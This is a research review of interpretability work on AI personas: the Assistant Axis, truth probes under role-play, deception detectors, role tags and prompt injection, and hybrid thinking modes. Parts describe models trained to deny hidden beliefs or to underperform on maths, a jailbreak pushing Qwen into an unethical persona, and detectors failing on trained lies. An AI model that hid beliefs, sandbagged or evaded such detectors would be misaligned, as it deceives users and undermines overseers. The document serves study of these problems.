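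Lu and colleagues also tested how much a reply's position on the axis depends on the user's latest message. They converted 15,000 messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

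That would make the axis more like a thermometer than a record of accumulated drift. A model would move away over a long conversation because the user's messages became more personal or more insistent, and a request for a checklist could bring it straight back. But the two R² values do not establish this. Suppose that a model has no memory of its earlier position, so that

pₜ = f(uₜ) + eₜ

where pₜ is the position of reply t, f(uₜ) is the effect of the user's message, and eₜ is random variation. The change since the previous reply is then

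pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = f(uₜ) − f(uₜ₋₁) + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

This change depends on two messages, but the regression includes only the latest. If messages explain 65% of the variation in position, and the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.55, the latest message will explain about 10% of the change. We would therefore expect the low value without any accumulation. It is also compatible with some accumulation, because a user's tenth message reflects the previous nine.

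The high value also has a simpler explanation. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, so an embedding that only distinguished coding from therapy would predict much of the variation. Repeating the regression within one kind of conversation would show how much the particular message matters.

One of Lu and colleagues' examples suggests that a model retains something from earlier turns. A jailbreak prompt made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, which moved it away from the assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and requests for explanations moved it back. Qwen returned to the normal range only after several explanations. Before that, it had consistently given unethical information, but afterward it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. If only the latest message mattered, one request for an explanation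 should have been enough to bring it back.

A better test is to ask the same question after different conversation histories. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with real coding sessions in *ContextEcho*. They copied a session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner, in which a model might say that it has no preferences.

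In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session. The question was the same, so the earlier conversation must have caused the difference. But the effect often appeared by the first point measured and did not keep growing, and shuffled or unrelated sessions had a comparable effect. Real content of almost any kind seems to make the model respond less like a conventional assistant fairly early. Ding and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the models' positions on the Assistant Axis might not have changed. Their result still qualifies the finding that coding keeps a model in the assistant persona, because a model may remain a conventional assistant while it works on code and yet be readier to answer a personal question afterwards.

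Danilov and colleagues found that models differ in how quickly they shift into role-play. They had another model play the user in ten-turn conversations, each starting from one of 12 emotional messages, and tracked features associated with vivid, in-character writing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the relevant feature was inactive on the first turn and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature was strongly active from the start, but at least half of the starting messages were already known to make Gemma theatrical, so this early activation is unsurprising. The feature's rise in Llama looks more like gradual drift, but the simulated user was reacting to Llama's replies and may have become more theatrical too.

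### A mode, a style or a topic

Every role and the default assistant answered the same 240 questions, so the subject of the questions cannot explain the Assistant Axis. The answers still differed in subject and style, since a ghost talks about the dead and a bard writes ornately. The axis is calculated from activations averaged over the text of those answers. The judge also counted a response as full role-play only if it did not mention being an AI, so the wording partly determined which responses were included in the calculation.

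Lu and colleagues also applied their persona components to 18,777 ordinary assistant replies, where the components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the total variation in activations. Either ordinary replies differ a great deal in persona, or the components also carry information about subject and tone.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. In English, its cosine with the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two of their own runs. They then translated everything into 30 other languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so noise explains little of the difference, although nobody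 checked the translations.

In all 30 languages, the default assistant's replies were also further from the assistant end of the English axis than its English replies. A reading that would suggest drift in English could therefore be normal in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues also estimated which words each end of the axis makes more likely. In most languages, these were words such as "recommendations" and "policies" at the assistant end and mostly Chinese literary terms at the other, which looks like a contrast between practical and literary writing.

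However, personas differ in more than style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares sets of eight directions that carry information about persona, style or topic across several fields. About 18% of the persona set overlapped with the style set and about 10% with the topic set, compared with less than 0.2% expected by chance. Personas were therefore related to style but mostly separate from it. That study used a different set of persona directions, and its example of a style difference is formal versus casual writing rather than plain versus theatrical.

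Danilov and colleagues suggest a more specific interpretation, that one feature in Gemma 3 4B separates immersed performance from detached answering, whoever the character is. This feature, for immersive writing, was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant replies, but in at least 97.5% of replies written as a janitor, a robot or a dog, and in every story. Steering the model along the feature's direction also moved its activations along an axis between the assistant and the characters. If this interpretation is right, the feature represents a response mode that role-play shares with storytelling.

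But the feature was active in only 45% of replies from Jane, an English teacher whose manner was the closest to the assistant's. The feature missed more than half of her replies if the mode is "playing a character", but many of those replies may not have been in the mode if it is immersive performance. The Assistant Axis could also detect theatrical characters more reliably than quiet ones.

Some assistant features also stay active when the model plays a character. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and from each of the four characters. A feature for being an artificial system or language model was active in 47% to 98.9% of the characters' replies. Placing replies on a single axis from assistant to character hides this overlap. Danilov and colleagues add that most such features are nearly absent from stories,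 but the task may explain this difference, since a request for a story contains no upset user to comfort.

The evidence suggests that the Assistant Axis mixes identity, immersion and style, and that topic matters mainly because some topics invite a more personal or literary reply. A direct test would separate these properties by having the assistant write dramatic prose as itself and having a character answer in plain, practical sentences. If the axis tracks who is speaking, the assistant's dramatic prose should stay near the assistant end and the character's plain answers should not.

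### A character who doesn't know the answer

Adopting a character can also change a model's other modes, such as whether it answers a question or replies that it doesn't know. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

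In the part of the computation that the researchers traced, features for "preschool student" activated features for young children, although the prompt had not mentioned an age. These activated features for speaking as a child, and the child features then strengthened an "I don't know" response. Amplifying just one of the child features, with no character assigned, made the model say it was five years old when asked its age.

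The difficulty of the problem also mattered. The preschooler answered when asked for the square root of 25 but declined for 27, and a feature for problems without an easy solution was active for 27 but not for 25. Amplifying this feature made the preschooler more likely to decline the easier question too. The feature was also active when the graduate student was asked the harder question, but the graduate student still answered, so in this case the refusal depended on both the character and the problem. The researchers present the work as preliminary, and it traces a single prompt.

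## Whether playing a role changes what the model represents as true

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light waves travel through an aether, a theory that physicists have since abandoned. Speaking as the assistant, the same model would say that there is no aether. If its activations still represent the claim as false while it plays Darwin, an observer could recognise role-play from the mismatch between what the model says and what it represents as true. This method would not work if the role also changed how the activations represent the claim.

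### How a truth probe works

Researchers look for this mismatch with a truth probe, a linear probe trained on statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany". They usually use the activation at the last token of each statement. A high score means that this activation resembles those of true statements.

Such probes often work on subjects outside their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, moral judgements and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

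The fictional statements show that "true" can be ambiguous. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true, although Frodo never existed. The probes may therefore detect something closer to "correct in this context". If so, a probe could score the aether claim as true when a model plays Darwin, even if the model still represents modern physics. A probe might also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, or how likely it is to appear in a text.

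### Claims that Darwin would have believed

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 claims that are false today but that the persona would have believed, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how a model represents them cannot come from whether they are true.

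The researchers gave models these personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, which did not name the person
- persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- character training, which starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and adds self-descriptions in character

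For comparison, they trained other copies to give bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. The role-play itself succeeded, with Llama 3.3 70B identifying as the character every time under the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning.

To compare the trained models, Sturgeon and colleagues put the probe's scores on a common scale,

s = (p − F) / (T − F)

where p is the raw score for a claim, and F and T are the average raw scores for false and true statements. An average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. They also tested behaviour by having the model assert a claim and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate question tested whether the model would reason from the claim.

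| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in probe score | What the change measures | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise in claims the persona would have believed | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | Rise in believed claims relative to rejected ones | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise in claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | 56% | 82% |

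The three probe figures measure slightly different things. A fairer comparison of the first two kinds of training uses believed claims relative to rejected ones at layer 56 of 80. By that measure, character training produced a change of +0.201 and persona fine-tuning produced almost none. The +0.201 comes from a probe retrained on the new model. The original probe gives +0.04, and the original direction with a recalibrated scale gives +0.39. All three estimates for character training are positive, so the sign of the effect is more certain than its size.

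The figure for emergent misalignment comes from the two most affected of 13 categories. Across all 13, the average rise in Llama was about 0.11, and the rise for endorsements of violence was only 0.03. Many of the claims also combine fact with a value judgment, such as that Stalin was a great leader who saved the Soviet Union. The probe may therefore have detected a change in what the model represents as good as well as in what it represents as true. The rise for ordinary factual errors was only 0.01, so the model still generally distinguished true from false.

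Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to speak as Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as a misaligned model. With 7,049 examples, claims that Lovelace would have believed rose by 0.17, while the misaligned model's claims about atrocities rose by 0.44, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. The 0.44 rise is well above the 0.28 in the main result for the same amount of training, which is another reason to trust the order of the effects more than their exact sizes.

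After persona fine-tuning, the models often withdrew their characters' false claims when challenged, even while staying in character. They did not give in to every challenge, however, and defended 64.9% of the claims that were true and accepted in the character's time.

The misaligned model's behaviour is harder to interpret. It defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts whose probe scores had hardly moved. A general tendency to stand by its earlier statements wouldn't explain this, because the model defended true statements only 35% of the time. For this model, the behavioural test does not confirm the probe results.

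### Why a gap of 0.86 can still be shallow

Under the system prompt, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods grew by 0.86. That seems to contradict Sturgeon and colleagues' conclusion that role-play is shallow, because it is much larger than any change in the table. But it uses the probe's raw scores rather than the scale from 0 to 1, and it compares two changes:

gap = (change in believed claims) − (change in rejected claims)

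At layer 30, where the paper breaks the changes down by type of claim, the system prompt lowered the average score of believed claims by 0.91 and that of rejected claims by 1.88. The gap is therefore

−0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97

The same calculation at layer 56 gives the reported +0.86. The gap can therefore be positive even if claims the persona would have believed move away from "true", as long as those it would have rejected move further. At layer 30, scores fell for every type of statement, including by 2.38 for simple, timeless truths. The persona reduced the fall for claims it would have believed, but did not raise their scores.

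How large the gap looks also depends on the units. When Qwen 3 8B received the biographical questions and answers, the gap was 1.18 in raw scores but only 0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1, although the two figures come from slightly different set-ups. The gap under Qwen's system prompt was also 0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale.

One weakness of this explanation is that chat formatting can shift all of a probe's raw scores, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, so the general fall may be unrelated to truth. They also report that at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, a probe trained on plain text could not distinguish true statements from false ones in chat format. This casts doubt on the breakdown and the +0.124 for character training, both measured at layer 30. At layer 56, the probe ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, and believed claims still scored close to rejected ones. That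 is better evidence that prompting has a shallow effect.

Another test uses truths that people in a character's era rejected. If a prompt made the model represent the world as Darwin's contemporaries saw it, the probe's truth scores should have fallen more for truths they denied than for truths they accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference under prompting, biographical examples or persona fine-tuning. After character training, a retrained probe did detect this difference in Llama, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

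Much of the gap isn't specific to the character either. With 32 biographical facts about the right person, the gap in Llama was 0.88. Facts about a mixture of the other personas produced a gap of 0.67, and general encyclopedia facts 0.33. An old-fashioned context may make old-fashioned claims less surprising. A separate probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing claims people of the time believed from claims they rejected, so the model does represent what they believed. But that probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

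### A second instrument

A different method also suggests that a prompt leaves a trace that training can remove. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B. They then used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a middle-layer activation would promote in the output, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared, including Chinese equivalents.

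In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained the fact than when it contained no fact. They were not prominent in a model trained on thousands of documents that treated the fact as true. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in each document's prompt. When this model was given a new false fact in the prompt, the lens output was similar to that for a true fact.

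The original model rarely went along with the false facts, so the researchers measured its activations on text that a trained model had written. It might have represented those sentences as wrong because it would not have written them itself, but the results were similar when the models had read only the prompt.

Although persona fine-tuning is also training, it hardly moved the truth probe, perhaps because of what its 300 examples contained. Some of the questions were about smells that bring back memories or whether people can change, which a model can answer as Darwin without asserting anything false about nature. Sutradhar and Roger's documents, by contrast, asserted the false facts directly. The shallow effect of persona fine-tuning may therefore not extend to role-play in general.

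### When a conversation reverses the direction

Lampinen and colleagues found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions, supplied each possible answer as the model's reply, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they computed

margin = (score of the correct answer) − (score of the incorrect answer)

and added the margins together. A negative total means that incorrect answers lie further towards the "factual" end than correct ones.

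In the opposite-day test, the margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the two examples of reversed answers. The accuracy of the model's answers on general facts also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction for ethical answers reversed as well, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the answer expected in context, which is normally the true one. So they trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, always labelling answers by their actual truth. They wanted the new direction to keep representing truth when an instruction reversed the answers.

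*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this choice of training data can matter. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The truth and the required answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally cases cannot learn which of the two to track.

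In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth was still readable, although this second probe had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. A reversed truth probe therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped representing the truth.

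The improved direction of Lampinen and colleagues still reversed in two longer conversations, but only for questions about the conversation's topic, where the margin became negative. One conversation concerned the model's consciousness. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. After each, the direction still separated correct from incorrect answers to general questions, and accuracy on general facts remained 95.0%. The model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, and from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras.

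The direction can also swing back quickly, as it did in the scripted argument between two copies of a model. In the chakra conversation, it moved partway back after the user said the conversation had been an evaluation and the scripted model criticised its own replies.

Openly fictional stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it for questions related to the story, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect. Stating a position in its own voice therefore seems to affect the model more than reading or writing about the same subject does. Lampinen and colleagues take this difference, together with the rapid swings, as a sign that the model is playing a role rather than changing a belief.

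The improved probe may still have Jayabahu's problem. Training on opposite day separates the truth from an answer reversed on request, but not from what a speaker sincerely claims, because nobody on opposite day sincerely claims anything false. A probe that tracked sincere claims would pass the opposite-day test but reverse in the chakra conversation. Researchers could check this by adding role-play conversations to the training data, labelling each answer by whether it is actually true, and testing the probe on new characters.

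Ying and colleagues give some reason to expect that a better probe is possible. In one test, they introduced statements with "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and labelled the true statements as dishonest, because the user expected falsehoods. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the expected answer would score near 1. Their ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither well. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one, including this one. So when a single truth probe fails in role-play, the activations may still contain the relevant information.

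### Why the two studies disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play barely affects what a model represents as true, while Lampinen and colleagues conclude that it can reverse a factuality direction. Their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Where the claim appears | In the user's message | In the model's answer |
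| What the claims concern | Beliefs and errors of the character's era | The conversation's topic, and general facts |
| How the role arises | Prompt, biographical facts or training | Several turns of replayed or live conversation |
| What the comparison shows | One set of false claims against another | Correct against incorrect answers |

It could matter whether the claim is in the user's turn or the model's, since a model playing Darwin does not have to agree with its user. A probe that reads the user's message might miss a change that affects only Darwin's own lines. But when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the claims in the model's turn, the results did not change significantly, so position alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

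Replaying scripted conversations doesn't explain the reversal either. Lampinen and colleagues mostly used scripts that Gemma had not written. But when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it, the direction reversed in much the same way.

The choice of questions is a better explanation. In Gemma, only answers about the conversation's own topic reversed. The Darwin prompt described who he was, how he spoke and what he knew, but did not argue for the aether or any other Victorian error. Most of the claims Sturgeon and colleagues tested may therefore be more like the general facts that held steady in Gemma.

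Gemma's conversations also contained earlier replies in which the model had taken a position. A persona prompt contains no such replies, and the biographical examples mostly committed the model to facts about a person's life. To test this explanation, researchers could have a model playing Darwin defend the aether for several turns, then score claims about the aether and about unrelated Victorian errors. If only the aether claims moved towards "true", the two studies would be compatible.

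The models and probes may also account for some of the difference. Within the Gemma 3 family, the reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter model. A probe applied at the word "Yes" or "No" can also easily pick up whether the answer fits the conversation, whereas a bare statement has no expected answer. Neither study measured the models' positions on the Assistant Axis, which might have shown how far each role moved them away from the assistant.

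### Actors, liars and lie detectors

A truth probe could be used as a lie detector that flags any statement a model generates but represents as false. But if role-play doesn't change the truth signal, the detector will also flag false lines that the model writes for a villain. If a conversation reverses the signal, the detector may miss false statements that a user takes seriously.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers also lack suitable examples for testing such detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Chat models seldom deceive strategically unprompted, so researchers often assign them roles. For example, one test set in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) contains 371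 scenarios in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie.

Smith and colleagues discuss a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, beginning "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", and said that all the documents were safe. MASK would label this reply dishonest, although the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

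Some evidence supports that interpretation. Larger and newer Google models judged most of the MASK scenarios unlikely to occur in real use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. When told "You can stop roleplaying now", the models almost always returned to their own identity. However, asking whether a scenario is realistic may make a model treat it as artificial.

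Other prompts seem to change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept that identity under ordinary questioning, but it did not when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. If being told it was Qwen changed what Gemini represented about itself, its statement "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. The contrast between the two prompts resembles the difference in Gemma between conversations and openly fictional stories, although Smith and colleagues observed only behaviour. Labelling every false statement as deception therefore mixes lies with fiction and errors caused by the prompt.

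Shkolnikov argues that giving a character a goal does not make that goal the model's own, and proposes comparing two falsehoods in a stock-trading game. One is denying an illegal trade the model made, which protects the profit. The other is admitting to an illegal trade it did not make, which brings no benefit. A model that tends to tell only the profitable falsehood is responding to the advantage of misleading someone. But a model playing a crooked trader would do the same, so this test can distinguish useful lies from arbitrary errors but not deception from role-play. A more direct comparison would keep the character and the false line the same and vary only whether the user knows the scene is fictional.

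The best reply to Smith and colleagues is to test only whether a model says something it believes to be false, regardless of its intent. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something, using two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One of the 13 was trained to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "je suis allée". It was acting on information it denied having, and the conversation contained no request to play a role.

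Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief, and tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. Among the versions with a secret about gender, the older Qwen model used the secret in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. Models trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. By contrast, the researchers found limited evidence of real hidden beliefs in seven earlier families of trained models, many built on Llama 3.3 70B.

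Detectors that worked well on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The table gives the median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Training does not explain all of this decline. When Cooney and colleagues gave models the secret about gender in a system prompt instead, the first and third detectors were still near chance, so they seem to transfer poorly to this kind of secret. The probe that used the follow-up question scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its later decline. The cut-offs contributed too, since the AUROC of the probe on the model's reply fell only from 0.91 to 0.75.

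This reply makes it much more likely that the models hold the beliefs they deny, but it does not establish why they deny them. The researchers created the training examples by having models follow a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour, editing the responses, and then removing the prompt. The trained models may therefore be playing the same role without the prompt. Cooney and colleagues think such detectors are potentially useful alongside other audits, but far from reliable enough to support confident claims about what a model believes. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

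## Reasoning privately or answering the user

A reasoning model responds to a message by first writing a chain of thought, which most chat interfaces hide, and then an answer for the user. Someone who asks when to plant tomatoes wants a short answer, but the reasoning before it may include half-relevant facts or abandoned ideas. The model has to keep track of whether it is writing the reasoning or the answer, so its activations might represent this distinction.

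### Tags in a single stream of text

A chat interface shows separate messages, but the model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, including its own reasoning and any web pages it has fetched. Software separates the parts with role tags, which label each one as system instructions, user text, reasoning, an answer or tool output. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the reasoning and the answer both have an assistant label, and a second label marks the reasoning as "analysis" and the answer as "final".

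*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains why developers separated reasoning from answers. Previously, users asked models to think step by step, and models wrote their reasoning and answer together, so rewarding concise answers also penalised the dead ends and changes of mind that help a model find the answer. With separate roles, developers can train each kind of text for its own purpose. The role tags also signal that the model should follow a user's request, treat tool output as information, and build on the conclusions of its own reasoning.

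A model can use its reasoning without being able to report it. In an informal account of their research, Ye and colleagues note that many models deny having reasoned at all once they are writing the answer. The reasoning is still in the sequence and still affects the answer. A few models, such as DeepSeek V4, can quote it.

### Probes that can learn only the tag

A probe trained on real conversations could rely on the style of the reasoning instead of its tag. For example, gpt-oss-20b often opens its reasoning with "The user wants" and continues in short sentence fragments.

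Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the text constant. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped every passage in each of the five tags. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, appeared as a user's message, as reasoning, as tool output and so on. They discarded the activations at the tags and trained the probes on the rest. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probes could distinguish the versions only by the tag's effect on the remaining activations.

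A passage's position could still have revealed its mode, because in many models the answer follows a block of reasoning, so a passage tagged as an answer starts later in the sequence. To control for this, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block and matching filler before the other versions of the passage.

The probe extends the linear probe from two classes to five. It computes a score for each role r from the activation x,

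sᵣ = wᵣ · x + bᵣ

and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1:

P(r) = exp(sᵣ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₅))

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes for gpt-oss-20b to a conversation in which a beginner asks the model two questions about growing tomatoes. They did this three times, changing only the tags. The table gives the average probability that the middle-layer probe assigned to each text's original role.

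| Tags in the conversation | Reasoning | User's messages | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The first row shows that the probes work on real dialogue, although they had seen none in training. Surprisingly, the second row shows that removing every tag made almost no difference, even though the probes had learned only how tags affect activations. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate signals for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". Both move the activations in the same direction, and the style is enough by itself. In the third row, where the tag contradicted the style, the probe followed the style and gave the mislabelled reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text.

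### Knowing one's mode from one's own words

If this is right, a model infers its mode largely from the words in its context. The software and the tags record which text is reasoning, but the model's activations mostly follow the style. A model that slipped into reasoning style halfway through an answer would represent that passage as reasoning, whatever its tag. This representation would fail one criterion for introspection, that the model must not work out its state from text it has already written. The model could also mistake outside text for its own reasoning if the style were similar enough.

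The second row alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe has no category for untagged text, so its scores for the other roles must add up to 100%. A passage that only slightly resembles reasoning can therefore get a high reasoning score if it resembles the other roles even less. Inferring the role is also reasonable when the tags are missing, since a sentence beginning "The user wants" is very unlikely to come from the user. The third row is better evidence because the correct role was available there and the probe still gave a higher score to the role that matched the style.

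Alternatively, the signal may represent the model's expectation that reasoning-like words will follow, rather than "this is my reasoning". Reasoning tags give the model some grounds for this expectation even when they contain a barbecue advertisement, and so do several sentences of untagged reasoning. A probe that detected this expectation would produce all three rows of the table, even if the model had no concept of whose text it was.

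Some cues are as small as a missing space. Reasoning in gpt-oss-20b starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a paragraph. Only the token without the space strongly raises the probability of reasoning.

The comparison across several models didn't include reasoning. Ye and colleagues took 200 sets of user messages, had four open-weight models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters write new answers, and then labelled each whole conversation as tool output. The probes still gave the users' messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and the answers an 85% to 98% probability of being answers. The false tag raised the probability of tool output for the users' messages from at most about 5% to between 9% and 20%. In the informal account, Ye and colleagues add that linear probes separate reasoning from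 other roles less often in other models and that gpt-oss-20b is an especially good case, so the finding about reasoning depends heavily on one favourable model.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning direction that the probe found drives the model's behaviour. Mogford replicated the main results but could not determine this. One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions measure the role signal downstream and do not cause it.

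### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Hybrid models let the user turn private reasoning off. A control token in the prompt selects either a thinking mode, in which the model writes a full chain of thought, or a non-thinking mode, in which it leaves the reasoning block empty and answers immediately. If the modes were fully separate, the non-thinking output would look like that of a model that had never learned to reason at length.

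Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared the two modes of Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has only a direct mode. They tested the models on two sets of maths problems, MATH500 and the harder AIME24, and a set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA. They counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which they treated as a sign of leftover reasoning. The counts below are totals over all answers, and the lengths are averages in tokens.

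| Test | Length, thinking | Length, non-thinking | Length, older model | Reflective words, thinking | Reflective words, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 | 83,703 | 646 |
| AIME24 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 | 12,184 | 184 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 | 66,152 | 616 |

The older model used none of these words. The control token still has a large effect. After adjusting for the difference in length, reflective words were roughly 20 to 28 times rarer in the non-thinking mode.

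Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the non-thinking mode "is still thinking". They used a language model as a judge, and it found reasoning in the visible part of 92% to 100% of non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models. That category is very broad, because any answer that shows a chain of reasoning counts, including a worked solution to a maths problem. In the paper's example, the prompt even includes an instruction to reason step by step. The paper also doesn't report verdicts for the older model, whose worked solutions might have received the same label.

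A second experiment is more convincing because it compared copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy was trained on 80,000 examples with thinking, another on 80,000 direct answers, and a third on a mixture. On MATH500, the copy trained on direct answers wrote 430 tokens on average and no reflective words. The mixed copy in its non-thinking mode wrote 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflective words in total, not far below the 105,655 in its thinking mode, so learning to think had changed how it answered directly. On AIME24, however, the mixed copy wrote only 854 tokens in non-thinking mode and used a single reflective word, so how much thinking leaks into direct answers depends greatly on the questions.

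Teaching the model to think first, and adding direct answers only in a second phase with more data, reduced the reasoning that leaked into those answers. On MATH500, non-thinking answers fell from 1,085 to 585 tokens and reflective words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed near 63%. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths questions, non-thinking answers also became shorter, but their accuracy fell from 81% to 61%, so some of the leaked reasoning had evidently been helping.

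The same group later tried to separate the modes inside the network. In *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), every layer has two MLPs, one for each mode, and the control token determines which set the model uses for the entire response. The modes share all other components, including attention. On AIME24, a version built from Qwen3-4B averaged 0.35 reflective words and 4,101 tokens per non-thinking answer, compared with 6.01 and 8,665 for an ordinary network that received only the improved training. Non-thinking accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%, and accuracy with thinking hardly changed.

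This suggests that the two modes interfere with each other when they share MLPs, although the extra parameters may account for some of the gain in accuracy. The results for the older Qwen2.5-7B are harder to interpret because several of its baseline figures are identical to those of a model from the group's earlier study, which used different training data.

Long answers can also contain few reflective words. For the released Qwen3-4B, *Path-Lock Expert* reports non-thinking answers of 12,506 tokens on AIME24, about three-quarters as long as the model's thinking answers, with only one reflective word in every six answers. The earlier study measured 4,636 tokens for the same model and test, perhaps with a different length limit. A very long answer without a "wait" in it may be hidden deliberation, a detailed explanation or repetition.

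Activations could help distinguish these, but both studies measured only the output. Applying role probes to non-thinking answers could show which passages the model represents as reasoning. Because those probes follow style so closely, they would need a text-only baseline.

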